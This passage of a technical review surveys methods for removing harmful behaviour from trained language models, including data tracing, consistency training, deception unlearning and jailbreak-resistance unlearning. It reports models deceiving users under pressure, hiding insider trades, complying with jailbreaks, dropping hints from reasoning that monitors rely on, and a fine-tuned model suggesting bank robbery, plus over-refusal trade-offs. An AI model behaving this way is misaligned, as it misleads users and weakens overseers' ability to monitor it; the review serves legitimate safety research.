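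The planted data made the task easier in some ways. Between 2% and 10% of the examples were harmful, human labellers had already identified them, and SFT had only just introduced the behaviour. Tracing has worked best under such conditions and has often failed on habits a model had before SFT. OPT dates from 2022 and Llama 2 from 2023, and even Llama 3.1 8B is far smaller and less heavily trained than the assistants companies now deploy. We can't tell from these experiments whether LANCET would work on a model whose harmful behaviour had persisted through several stages of preference training and reinforcement learning.

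The experiments don't show a saving in computation either. Zhang and colleagues say retraining takes a lot of computation, but they ran LANCET's correction for 4,000 steps of 32 examples, or 128,000 examples. Retraining with two passes over the safe part of Safe RLHF would take about 80,000. On BeaverTails, the correction processed more than five times as many examples as retraining would have. The comparison would favour LANCET for a model with millions of alignment examples, provided the correction didn't need more examples as the dataset grew. The best checkpoint may also have come early, in which case a shorter run would have been enough.

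### What "no human involvement" still needs

LANCET does not require anyone to label training examples or write better answers during the correction. Other parts of the method depend on people, or on models that learned from people's judgements, so Zhang and colleagues' claim that it "needs no human involvement" is only partly accurate.

The bad outputs have to be found before the model can be corrected. The experiments used a cost model to find them, by measuring how much more harmful contamination had made the model's answers. A developer has no uncontaminated copy of the model to compare with, so users, testers or a safety classifier would have to report the problem.

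The cost and reward models learn from human labels, which is a serious limitation when the problem is outdated norms, the case that Zhang and colleagues use to motivate their work. In their example, a model praises *Gone with the Wind* without mentioning its portrayal of race. A cost model trained on older judgements might not rate this answer as harmful. It would then neither flag the answer as a query nor favour a checkpoint that no longer produced it. People would have to supply new judgements, or at least a written policy for an AI judge. None of the experiments tested a change of norms, because the planted examples were harmful by the datasets' own labels.

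LANCET also needs good examples in the training data, because it can only promote responses that people or other models have already written and selected. If nearly every example about a topic reflects the old norm, the search may find many responses to suppress and almost none to promote. The developer needs the complete training set as well as the model's weights, which rules out most people who build on someone else's model.

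On Safe RLHF, LANCET and the methods it was compared with were all largely automated, because GPT-4o wrote the corrected answers that the other methods used. The test shows that LANCET did better than one particular way of using AI-written corrections, but not that it can replace human-written ones.

### Later work

No one appears to have published an independent replication of these results, and no later paper seems to use LANCET as a baseline. Coalson and colleagues' method also works without human preference labels, but it scores single tokens and trains with a different loss, so its results don't test LANCET.

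The closest later test is the safety experiment in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, which used OLMo 2 7B and did not depend on planted harm. Its influence queries were refusals, so the lowest-scoring training examples, which should discourage refusal, correspond to LANCET's forget set. The researchers rewrote the responses in those examples as refusals and retrained the model. Its safety score rose from 0.79 to 0.83 on WildJailbreak and stayed at 0.84 on HarmBench. Its score on XSTest, which penalises needless refusals, fell from 0.52 to 0.37, compared with 0.50 when they rewrote random examples. They attribute this trade-off to overly broad safety queries. Zhang and colleagues' queries were similarly broad, covering up to 19 categories of harm.

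## Giving the model a replacement answer

Suppressing a harmful answer does not specify what should replace it, and the good responses that LANCET promotes may answer other prompts. A more direct correction is to train the finished model towards a good answer to the same prompt. Rewriting the traced responses did this for models retrained from an earlier checkpoint.

The developer then needs good answers, and sometimes the model can write them itself, because many unwanted behaviours appear only in certain contexts. For example, a model may refuse a plain request for help with a crime but comply when the request is part of a story. The developer can collect the refusal and train the model to give it in the story version too. This requires neither annotators nor the original training data.

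### The model's own answers as targets

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested this method, which researchers call bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). For a plain prompt $x$ and a version $\tilde{x}$ with the misleading context added, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x}), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$$

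BCT is ordinary SFT, except that the target answers a different prompt from the one the model sees. For their jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only the harmful requests that the model refused without a jailbreak but answered with one. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT cut the attack success rate in one test from 67.8% to 2.9%. The model also answered noticeably fewer harmless requests that looked harmful, though the training data included no examples meant to prevent this.

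Answers from another model can work too, but they may give worse results than the model's own. In tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they believe, answers written by the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always gave worse results. For jailbreaks, answers from the previous generation of the same model family were sometimes better and sometimes worse.

A model's own answers don't help if it also behaves badly on the plain prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied BCT to models they had trained to misbehave. BCT reduced cheating on tasks by an average of 48.5 percentage points and emergent misalignment by 17.5, but sycophancy rose by 10, with large differences between runs. The sycophantic models often agreed with false claims even on the plain prompts, so the training targets contained the same fault. Developers therefore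 need to check the answers to plain prompts before training on them.

### Finding deception without annotators

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, build this check into the forget set. They want to remove deception, which they define as the model asserting something it doesn't hold true. Unlearning has to remove the link between a certain kind of context and a false answer without suppressing the facts, since an honest model needs them.

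They worked with two open reasoning models of 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 (R1-Distill below). Both write out their reasoning, called a trace, before the visible answer. One of QwQ's examples concerns where Concorde was assembled:

1. Tang and Khanna choose a question and a context that invites deception, $c^+$. Here, the system prompt (the operator's instructions, which come before the user's message) tells the model that its main objective is to keep the user happy by agreeing. The user then offers a wrong guess.
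2. QwQ answers in this context. Its trace states the correct place, Filton, and then decides to affirm the user's guess.
3. QwQ answers the bare question, which is the neutral context $c^-$, and gives Filton.
4. The example enters the forget set because the neutral answer is correct and the pressured answer asserts the user's false claim.

Each entry in the forget set contains the question, both contexts and both responses. The set therefore records the model's own failures, and another model would need a new set.

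A smaller group of examples comes from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. In one, the system prompt makes R1-Distill a public relations representative for Purdue Pharma, and a journalist asks whether the company misled people about the risks of OxyContin. The model answers no, though it answers yes when given a generic system prompt. For these examples, a judge model decides whether the pressured answer contradicts the neutral one.

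The search covered about 7,300 questions with wrong guesses and 1,000 MASK items. It produced 1,359 examples for R1-Distill and 2,760 for QwQ, of which 85% were available for training.

The word "deception" fits some of these examples poorly. When a user suggested that the Australian town bombed by Japan in February 1942 was Sydney, R1-Distill reasoned its way to Sydney without mentioning the correct answer, Darwin, in its trace. The example still qualified because the model had answered Darwin in the neutral context. Neutral answers are also unstable. When Tang and Khanna asked the original models the held-out questions again in the neutral context, at least two of R1-Distill's three answers were correct for only 46.7% of the questions, and at least two of QwQ's for 70.3%. To allow for this, they count a false answer as deceptive only if the same model doesn't usually make the same mistake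 in the neutral context.

Tang and Khanna count sycophancy as deception even when the model was told to agree with users, because the user still receives a false answer. One could also object that such a model is following instructions, but they separately test whether the correction reduces sycophancy that nobody requested.

### Two ways to fail

Write $y^D$ for the deceptive response and $y^H$ for the neutral one, each including its trace. NPO, the suppression loss that fades as the log-ratio falls, asks only for

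$$\pi_\theta(y^D \mid x, c^+) \ll \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^D \mid x, c^+)$$

and any other response can take the freed probability. On held-out questions, NPO reduced R1-Distill's deception rate from 50.4% to 25.0%. On QwQ the rate fell from 66.6% to 2.5%, but accuracy under pressure was only 22.4%, compared with 72.7% in the neutral context. Many answers kept the flattering tone and dropped only the false claim. One of them told the user "your intuition is *so close* to the truth!"

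NPO's standard setting was poorly suited to these long responses. They were about 500 tokens each, and at that length the loss saturates once tokens become roughly 15% less likely on average. Its gradient had almost vanished by step 50 of 500. Scaling the setting to response length reduced QwQ's deception to 0.3% and raised its accuracy under pressure to 54.2%, but the same setting made R1-Distill produce fluent paragraphs that did not answer the question. NPO can therefore do better than its headline result suggests, but it needs tuning for each model, and a model with a low deception rate can still be useless.

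The alternative is to copy the neutral response into the pressured context. Tang and Khanna call this counterfactual distillation, and it is BCT applied to their forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CD}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^H \mid x, c^+)\big], \qquad y^H \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, c^-)$$

Because the original model wrote the targets, this average equals a KL divergence plus a constant, as it does for self-generated replay. The divergence is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, c^-) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c^+)\big)$, and it reaches zero only when

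$$\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c^+) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, c^-)$$

A perfectly trained model would answer under pressure exactly as the original model answers without pressure. In the Concorde example, it would work out that the answer is Filton and say so, whatever the user had guessed.

This removed nearly all of the deception, leaving 2.5% on R1-Distill and 0.7% on QwQ. Accuracy under pressure rose to the neutral level on both models. Training took only about 13 minutes on two H100 processors.

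### Context blindness

The equation covers the whole response, including the trace. In the neutral context there is no pressure to mention, so the original model gives any mention of it a probability near zero. Counterfactual distillation trains the corrected model to make such mentions just as unlikely when the pressure is present. Tang and Khanna found that the effect extended to other uses of the system prompt, and they call the result context blindness.

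A test of secret-keeping used 30 prompts in which the system prompt gave the model a legitimate secret, such as a surprise party, to keep from the user. Before counterfactual distillation, R1-Distill kept 28 of the secrets and QwQ kept 27. Afterwards, each kept 2. The corrected models mostly dropped their assigned role and answered as a detached assistant, often listing the secret among several possibilities.

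The models also became worse at following ordinary instructions in the system prompt, such as writing in capitals or answering in three bullet points. Adherence fell from 82.4% to 54.8% on R1-Distill and from 94.2% to 74.8% on QwQ. QwQ had always followed an instruction to use no commas, but after the correction it did so only 20% of the time. Role play, fiction, games and debating an assigned side were unaffected.

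The usual tests of utility showed no damage. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, either rose or fell by less than one percentage point. Neither test uses a system prompt, so they could not detect the problem.

The severity of the blindness seems to depend heavily on the training examples. Counterfactual distillation trained on 500 examples, including 66 from MASK for R1-Distill and 90 for QwQ. NPO needed a usable deceptive response for each example, so its 500 included only 11 and 7 from MASK. When Tang and Khanna gave counterfactual distillation the same examples as NPO, it kept 5 secrets on R1-Distill and 20 on QwQ, compared with 25 and 18 for NPO. Most of the secrets lost on QwQ may therefore be due to the MASK examples, many of which train the model to answer as a generic assistant when the system prompt has assigned it a role.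 Copying still did some harm on QwQ with NPO's examples, since adherence was 89.4% and only 31% of traces mentioned the user.

In some MASK examples, the pressured prompt also supplied the facts needed for a correct answer, so replacing the prompt removed those facts. Tang and Khanna ruled out this narrower explanation because dropping these examples hardly improved secret-keeping.

In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, another group (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found part of the same problem after training two smaller models with BCT to ignore misleading hints in multiple-choice questions. On questions where a hint still changed the answer, the trained models mentioned the hint much less often than the originals did, which made its influence harder to see. Anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning would lose useful evidence.

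Their remedy is to match how often the model follows the hint, without prescribing what it writes. Let $p$ be the share of sampled responses that follow the hint when it is present, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the share that pick the same answer without it. Reinforcement learning gives each response the reward

$$r = -(p - p_{\mathrm{ref}})(T - p)$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response follows the hint and 0 if not. With $p = 0.4$ and $p_{\mathrm{ref}} = 0.05$, a response that follows the hint gets −0.21 and one that doesn't gets +0.14. The trace has no direct effect on the reward. On hints not used in training, this reduced hint-following at least as much as BCT did, and the models mentioned the hints about as often as before. It needed only 64 questions, but 128 sampled responses for each version of every question, so it took more computation.

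In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) have the model write a fresh response to the misleading prompt at each step, and a frozen copy given only the plain prompt scores every token. This minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction from training on fixed copied answers, averaged over the corrected model's responses. Across three models, sycophantic answers fell from 15.4% to 8.1% with fresh responses and to 11.2% with copied answers. One model lost 15 to 35 points on three capability tests with copied answers but at most about 7 with fresh ones. Because the frozen copy isn't given the misleading context, it would probably give a low score to any reasoning that mentions it. The method might therefore also cause context blindness, which Han and colleagues did not test.

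### PACT: acknowledging the pressure and declining it

Tang and Khanna's own method, PACT, keeps the honest answer as the target but changes the reasoning before it. It adds a short acknowledgement $a(c^+)$ to the start of the neutral trace $t^H$. With $y^H$ now standing for the visible answer alone, the first part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aware}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a(c^+) \oplus t^H,\; y^H \mid x, c^+)\big]$$

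where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. In the Concorde example, the new trace would first note that the system prompt asks for agreement and that the user has suggested a particular place. It would then decide to work out the answer on its merits and continue with the original reasoning towards Filton. The acknowledgements are stock sentences, four for sycophancy and three for MASK, with the user's guess filled in.

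The second part is a retain set of legitimate uses of the system prompt. It has 390 prompts covering formatting rules, personas and secrets to keep, and the original model's own responses serve as targets:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PACT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aware}} - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{retain}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid s, u)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the system prompt and $u$ the user's message. Training alternates between the two parts.

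The table gives the results for R1-Distill first and QwQ second. The deception rates come from an automatic check that flagged false answers and an audit of those flags by Claude, a language model.

| | Deception | Secrets kept, of 30 | System-prompt adherence | Traces that mention the user | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.4% / 66.6% | 28 / 27 | 82.4% / 94.2% | 91% / 100% | 0 / 0 |
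| NPO | 25.0% / 2.5% | 25 / 18 | 82.6% / 96.6% | 76% / 100% | 0.32 / 0.42 |
| Counterfactual distillation | 2.5% / 0.7% | 2 / 2 | 54.8% / 74.8% | 14% / 34% | 0.26 / 0.32 |
| The same with the retain set | 4.2% / 0.0% | 24 / 26 | 82.8% / 94.4% | 15% / 40% | ≤ 0.53 / ≤ 0.82 |
| PACT without the retain set | 4.2% / 0.7% | 6 / 9 | 48.0% / 84.2% | 99% / 100% | ≤ 0.58 / ≤ 0.75 |
| PACT | 2.5% / 1.0% | 25 / 28 | 81.4% / 93.6% | 98% / 99% | 0.86 / 0.94 |

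PACT removed about as much deception as plain copying and kept the models' use of context close to its original level. When Tang and Khanna judged the final answers, accuracy under pressure was 49.2% on R1-Distill and 73.1% on QwQ, nearly the same as in the neutral context. The original models scored 6.7% and 4.9% under pressure. The GSM8K score fell by 3.7 points on QwQ and did not change on R1-Distill.

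The deception rates come from one training run per model, with three deceptive items out of 120 for R1-Distill and three out of 286 for QwQ. About nine in ten of these items are instructed sycophancy, so the rates are weak evidence about other forms of deception.

The combined score is a forgetting score multiplied by a retention score. On R1-Distill, PACT reduced deception by 95% of the possible amount and restored 84% of the accuracy the model had lost under pressure. The forgetting score is the harmonic mean of these two figures, 0.89. The retention score is the harmonic mean of the shares kept on seven measures, 0.97, so the combined score is 0.86.

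A harmonic mean is very sensitive to its lowest value. Counterfactual distillation on QwQ kept at least 95% of the original score on four of the retention measures, but 79% on adherence, 34% on mentioning the user and 7% on secrets. The harmonic mean of these scores is 0.32, while an ordinary average would be about 0.74. Penalizing a single bad failure this heavily is defensible for an assistant, but it makes the differences between methods look larger.

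### What each part of PACT contributes

The retain set accounts for most of the improvement in behaviour. Adding it to plain counterfactual distillation brought secrets and adherence back almost to the original level, while adding only the acknowledgement did not. R1-Distill's adherence was lower with the acknowledgement alone (48.0%) than with plain copying (54.8%). The acknowledgement mainly restores mentions of the user in the trace.

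Without the trace measure, counterfactual distillation with the retain set would have combined scores of at most about 0.90 and 0.99, compared with 0.86 and 0.94 for PACT. We can give only upper bounds for the distillation scores because Tang and Khanna did not run GSM8K or MMLU on that version. The simpler version may therefore be just as good for a developer who doesn't monitor reasoning.

The trace measure is also rather easy for PACT to satisfy, because it counts any trace that contains the word "user", and the stock acknowledgement for sycophancy contains that word. Tang and Khanna say they have not tested whether a monitor would detect the pressure as reliably from these traces as from the original model's. The tests of context use resemble the retain set, since both consist largely of formatting rules and secrets. The specific rules and secrets were different, but an operator who relies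 on a long policy document or tool instructions should test those separately.

The corrected models also agreed less often with users' correct suggestions, with agreement falling from 88.9% to 52.8% on R1-Distill and from 91.5% to 77.0% on QwQ. Most of the drop came from questions that the model couldn't answer correctly by itself, where it can't tell a good suggestion from a bad one. Tang and Khanna regard this as a change of policy, not damage, and leave it out of the combined score. But R1-Distill's agreement also fell from 96% to 77% on questions it could answer correctly by itself, and this drop is harder to defend.

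Tang and Khanna also tried other sources for the target:

- **Reference answers without reasoning.** Training on the correct answers from the datasets removed the deception but taught the models to skip their reasoning. GSM8K scores fell from 94% to 37% on one model and 76% on the other.
- **The model's own answer without its trace.** On QwQ, this left eight times as many flagged answers as the full response did and lowered GSM8K from 94% to 79%.
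- **Answers written under an added honesty instruction.** These targets take account of the pressure, so the models kept most of their use of context. But they exist only where the instruction produced a correct answer, which was 153 to 239 of 700 items depending on the model. Deception fell only to 17.6% on R1-Distill and 4.4% on QwQ.

Adding an honesty instruction to the prompt, without any training, reduced deception to 18.3% and 7.6%. This is a useful baseline for deciding whether a correction is worth the effort.

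The contrastive filter used to build the forget set was not essential for removal. Counterfactual distillation on unfiltered examples left 3.3% and 0.3% deception, about the same as with the filter. The filter may be most useful for documenting which failures the model really had. It also protects against copying bad neutral answers, which matters more for models like Africa and Mani's.

### New triggers

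Tang and Khanna tested transfer with counterfactual distillation but not with PACT. They expect similar results for PACT because both methods train towards the same answers. This is plausible, but PACT's acknowledgements describe particular kinds of pressure, so PACT might do worse when none of them fits.

Every training example for sycophancy used the same system prompt, so the models could have learned only to disobey that one instruction, but they appear to have learned something broader. When the system prompt was removed, leaving only the user's wrong guess, the correction reduced the rate of false agreement from 16.9% to 3.9% on R1-Distill and from 8.8% to 0.0% on QwQ. The original models gave flagged answers on 23% to 75% of items when tested with three reworded instructions and one trigger placed in the user's message. The corrected models did so on 3% to 10% of items, compared with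 17% to 56% for NPO.

The correction also held up fairly well when the user kept pushing. Over three turns, in which the user asked whether the model was certain and then appealed to what other people believed, false agreement was 10.2% on R1-Distill, compared with 53.8% originally, and 3.0% on QwQ, compared with 76.6%.

The correction transferred less well to pressure that was less like the main training examples. On new MASK items where a persona had a reason to misstate facts, the rate of lying fell from 35% to 18% on R1-Distill and from 44% to 21% on QwQ. In a simulated trading job, the corrected models made fewer illegal trades on inside information, but once they had made one they were no less likely to conceal it. Tang and Khanna conclude that correcting deception by agents would need its own training examples.

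### Relearning and the cost of resisting it

A few steps of training on deceptive answers brought most of the deception back. On R1-Distill, ten steps raised PACT's share of flagged items from 7% to about 78%, above the original model's 63%. On QwQ, the share rose from 3% to between 59% and 75%, depending on the examples. Examples from questions not used in the correction worked about as well as those from the forget set. Plain counterfactual distillation was similarly fragile, so acknowledging the pressure did not make the correction last longer.

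Ordinary further training was much less harmful. After 100 steps on honest answers to related questions, the models corrected with counterfactual distillation still gave few deceptive answers. The deception also returned more readily than a model could learn it from scratch. After the same ten steps, the original models falsely agreed on only 31% to 44% of the items where they had previously been honest.

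This seems to be because counterfactual distillation added a late adjustment that cancels the effect of the pressure, and a small amount of training can undo it. A simple classifier could still tell from the models' activations whether a prompt contained the pressure, with 93% to 99% accuracy. The direction that separated pressured from neutral prompts had hardly changed in the early layers, but near the output the activations had moved to the opposite side. This evidence is indirect, because Tang and Khanna did not remove the adjustment to see whether the deception returned.

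Tang and Khanna also tried hardening counterfactual distillation. They simulated the contrary training during the correction and trained the model to stay honest afterwards. The hardened models resisted attacks close to the simulated one but failed against longer or stronger ones, and each training step took ten times as much computation. Hardening also made the models less responsive to context. Compared with unhardened counterfactual distillation on the same examples, adherence to the system prompt fell from 64.2% to 45.0% on R1-Distill and from 89.4% to 70.6% on QwQ, and almost no traces mentioned the user. PACT's retain set might prevent some of that loss, but Tang and Khanna have not yet combined it with hardening.

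## Harmful prompts the correction never saw

A developer can collect only a small share of the harmful prompts that users will send, so a correction also has to work on prompts outside that collection. After training on as few as 100 harmful questions, some models have resisted harmful questions and jailbreaks that were not in their training data. Corrections have been less reliable against open-ended harm, such as propaganda, and against triggers that nobody thought to test.

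A new prompt can differ from those used in the correction in four main ways:

- It is a new prompt from the same source, such as another question from the same benchmark.
- It concerns a new kind of harm. For example, the correction covered theft and the prompt asks about explosives.
- It makes a familiar request in adversarial wording, such as a jailbreak.
- It contains a new trigger or brings out a new behaviour. For example, a model that no longer agrees with users' false claims might still lie about its own actions.

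LANCET's unseen prompts tested only the first of these differences, while Tang and Khanna's reworded instructions and trading simulation tested the last. Many experiments combine two or more differences.

### Training on a hundred questions

In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) randomly split HarmBench's 200 standard harmful requests into equal training and test sets. For each training request, an uncensored language model wrote a harmful answer and GPT-4o wrote a refusal. The researchers added 1,000 ordinary conversations to preserve utility and used no jailbreaks in training.

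They call the test questions out-of-distribution because HarmBench's creators chose requests that differ from one another. But random halves of one benchmark cover much the same kinds of harm, so the plain test questions are more like new prompts from the same source. The jailbreaks add adversarial wording.

Their method, Safe Unlearning, applies NPO to the harmful answers and SFT to the refusals and ordinary conversations.

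The comparison also included two methods that act on the model's activations. RMU pushes the activations on harmful text towards a random vector, while circuit breakers push them towards being at right angles to the original activations. Both keep the activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

The table shows how often attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on the 100 test questions. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused.

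| | Plain question | Hand-written jailbreaks | Gradient-based attack | Rewriting by another model | Forced harmful opening | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 25% | 67.8% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 4.0% |
| SFT on refusals | 17% | 54.3% | 68% | 69% | 88% | 4.4% |
| DPO, large $\beta$ | 0% | 24.1% | 34% | 48% | 12% | 8.8% |
| DPO, small $\beta$ | 0% | 0.2% | 2% | 14% | 0% | 35.6% |
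| RMU | 0% | 0.5% | 8% | 9% | 0% | 11.6% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 3.9% | 3% | 7% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0% | 0.8% | 4% | 15% | 0% | 29.6% |

If we include one more attack, which evolves its prompts over many rounds, the average success rate is 71% without safety training, 62% after SFT and 3.5% after Safe Unlearning. The average for Safe Unlearning was also 3.5% on the questions used in training, so it worked about as well on new ones. On Mistral 7B, Safe Unlearning reduced the average on test questions from 81% to 6%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues call this spread to new questions a ripple effect, and report consistent results for Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

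The model in the first row is the original model after further training on the ordinary conversations. That training may have made it less safe, so the true improvement could be smaller. This doesn't affect the comparison with SFT, which used the same questions, refusals and conversations. SFT's poor result suggests that training a model on 100 refusals reduces harmful behaviour far less than also suppressing the harmful answers.

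### Why suppressing one answer affects others

Zhang, Yang and colleagues argue that refusal training teaches a model to recognise harmful questions, which a jailbreak can disguise. The harmful answer stays much the same whatever the disguise, so suppressing it works against many jailbreaks. They extend this argument to new questions by proposing that harmful answers on different subjects share internal representations.

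Their first evidence is a two-dimensional map of Llama's activations before the correction. Plain harmful questions form one cluster, but adding jailbreaks moves them into other clusters. Harmful answers, processed without their questions, form a cluster separate from harmless answers. Such maps can exaggerate the gaps between groups, and the harmless answers came from different questions than the harmful ones, so subject matter could explain part of the separation.

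Changes in probability provide more direct evidence. After Safe Unlearning, the model's perplexity on harmful answers to the test questions rose from 1.7 to about 590,000, while SFT left it at 1.7. In one of these answers, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 51% to 0.004%. The probability of the first word in a harmless answer about business etiquette barely changed, from 93.4% to 92.8%. Some harmful answers also shared steps, such as using false identity documents, or shared opening phrases that promised a plan.

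The same uncensored model wrote the harmful answers for both training and testing, so some of the rise in perplexity may reflect that model's style rather than the harmful content. The attack results don't have this problem because the corrected model wrote its own answers.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also argues that different types of harm share a mechanism. If so, the correction might not need examples of every type.

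The ripple effect was weaker where harmful answers have less in common. Many of the remaining failures came from requests for persuasive articles, such as one denying the scale of a genocide. Misleading articles vary more than instructions for a particular crime, which tend to repeat the same steps.

To test new kinds of harm more clearly, Zhang, Yang and colleagues applied a gradient-based attack to 240 AIR-Bench questions, 15 from each of the benchmark's 16 risk categories. Many failures involved subtle harms, such as discrimination in an apparently routine sorting task. Others depended on intent or policy, such as a question about building a chemical sprayer, which may be harmless or dangerous. Suppressing explicit criminal instructions gives a model little guidance on such cases.

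### Correcting single layers

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, tried to locate the harmful behaviour more precisely. Their method works in four steps:

1. The model answers a prompt, and an external classifier and the model itself rate the answer for harm.
2. If the answer is harmful, the method finds the token that the feed-forward layers did most to promote, giving some weight to its probability.
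3. It switches off the layers one at a time to find which contributes most to that token.
4. It changes the weights of that layer directly, without a long training run.

The last step treats the layer as a memory. A vector $k$, the key, describes the current context, and the weights $W$ turn it into an output $Wk$. The method chooses a weight change $\Delta$ that replaces this output with a harmless target $v$ while mostly preserving the outputs for a set of benign keys, the columns of $K_c$:

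$$\Delta = (v - Wk)\,k^\top \big(kk^\top + \lambda K_c K_c^\top\big)^{-1}$$

By the same formula, the correction changes the layer's output for a new prompt with key $x$ by $(v - Wk)$ multiplied by the number $k^\top (kk^\top + \lambda K_c K_c^\top)^{-1} x$. This number is large when the new key resembles the harmful one in ways that benign keys don't. The correction may not work on a jailbreak that produces a quite different key.

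Li, Wu and colleagues corrected three models on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and tested them on jailbroken questions from two other collections. Their method cut the attack success rate for Vicuna 7B on one collection, StrongREJECT, from 79.7% to 6.2%, compared with 66.1% for SFT and 21.9% for DPO. The researchers attribute this result partly to meanings and phrases that the training and test questions share, so the test may not involve many new kinds of harm, even though its source is new and its wording adversarial.

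The more precise search brought little measurable benefit over other unlearning methods. On the same Vicuna test, 6.9% of attacks succeeded after Safe Unlearning and 6.5% after CKU, which protects neurons that matter for useful knowledge. On Llama 2 7B, Safe Unlearning did better than SafeLLM (6.9% against 7.9%), despite the paper's claim that SafeLLM had the lowest rate in every case.

A stronger correction also reduced utility. When the limit on changes to benign outputs was 0.2, 3.1% of attacks succeeded and Vicuna won 68.8% of comparisons in a test of general helpfulness. Raising the limit to 0.5 reduced successful attacks to 1.3% but cut the win rate to 45.8%. The researchers did not measure refusals of harmless prompts. They call the forgetting irreversible but did not test whether further training could reverse it.

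### Listing what to keep

Instead of trying to cover every harmful request, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, specify only what the model should keep. Everything else becomes a target for forgetting, including harmless abilities. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big] \;-\; (1 - \lambda)\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{retain}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

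The second term is SFT on the material to keep, such as medical instructions. The first uses text that the model generates itself. For sequences of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it equals

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \mathrm{uniform}) - T \log V$$

Minimising this term makes every token equally likely, so the model produces gibberish outside the retained subject. When the output is close enough to random, the system replaces it with a fixed refusal. An implementation has to account for the model's whole distribution over next tokens, because just lowering the probability of text freshly sampled from the current model would have an average gradient of zero.

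Sasaki and colleagues tested four models with one to seven billion parameters on 317 harmful questions, both alone and combined with 20 types of jailbreak. When the models kept only their medical abilities, at most 0.3% of jailbreaks succeeded, compared with 10% to 53% for the original models. Average accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions stayed within about three percentage points of the original. The method used no harmful examples, so the harmful questions and jailbreaks were all new to it.

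After ordinary unlearning, which applied gradient ascent to 40,000 harmful examples, 21% to 42% of jailbreaks still succeeded. A map of one model's activations suggests that this was because the jailbreaks had moved harmful prompts towards ordinary ones, outside the region that unlearning had affected. The success rate also depended on the material used to preserve the models' other abilities. On the three smaller models, it was 21% to 26% when they also trained on medical data, but at most 11% when they trained on mathematics.

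Exclusive Unlearning greatly reduces a model's general ability. When it was used to retain only medicine in OLMo 2 7B, the model's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 71% to 0.4%, and its general knowledge score fell from 44% to 23%, about chance level. The method might suit a narrow medical tool, but a correction to a general assistant has to preserve far more of the model's abilities. Even in a medical tool, a harmful request about misusing a drug could fall within the retained subject, and the tests did not examine such requests separately. Fine-tuning on 400 ordinary instructions also weakened the protection, raising the attack success rate to about 40%.

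### Does a wider forget set help?

Developers who want to cover more kinds of harm may lack experts to write the examples. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to create a forget set from just the name of a subject. The model listed ten subtopics and wrote 20 points on each subtopic for each of four audiences, from elementary-school pupils to PhD students. It then wrote five short textbook chapters on each point, 4,000 in total, and the researchers kept the 20,000 longest sentences.

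They compared forget sets on two models with three unlearning methods. The score was half the percentage drop in accuracy on the forgotten subject, plus half the average percentage change on general tests. For example, cutting subject accuracy by 50% and general performance by 4% would score $25 - 2 = 23$. On average, the textbook set scored lower than an expert-written set for biosecurity (17.8 against 22.4) but higher for cybersecurity (17.3 against 15.0).

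Zhu and colleagues then removed the steps that add variety:

| | All steps | Chapters written directly from the subject name |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 17.8 | 14.2 |
| Cybersecurity | 17.3 | 16.9 |
| Harry Potter | 28.1 | 21.7 |

Wider coverage in the forget set helped with biosecurity and Harry Potter but made little difference for cybersecurity. These were multiple-choice tests of knowledge, so they show that a varied forget set can affect answers to new questions on the same subject, but not that it would make a model refuse new harmful requests.

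*Exclusive Unlearning* provides evidence on harmful requests, though only from Llama 3.2 1B. When Sasaki and colleagues shortened the user prompts in the self-generated text from 64 tokens to 16, the jailbreak success rate rose from at most 0.3% to between 33% and 40%. Changing the response length made little difference. They conclude that covering a broad range of prompts is particularly important. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better to collect varied prompts than many answers to similar ones.

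### Reversing broad misalignment with harmless data

Emergent misalignment also shows how behaviour can spread from one subject to another. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied both the spread of harmful behaviour and its reversal. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, each set containing bad answers in one field, such as insecure code, health advice or car maintenance. They then gave the models 44 unrelated prompts and counted answers that showed an intention to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. One model trained on bad car advice suggested that someone who needed money rob a bank.

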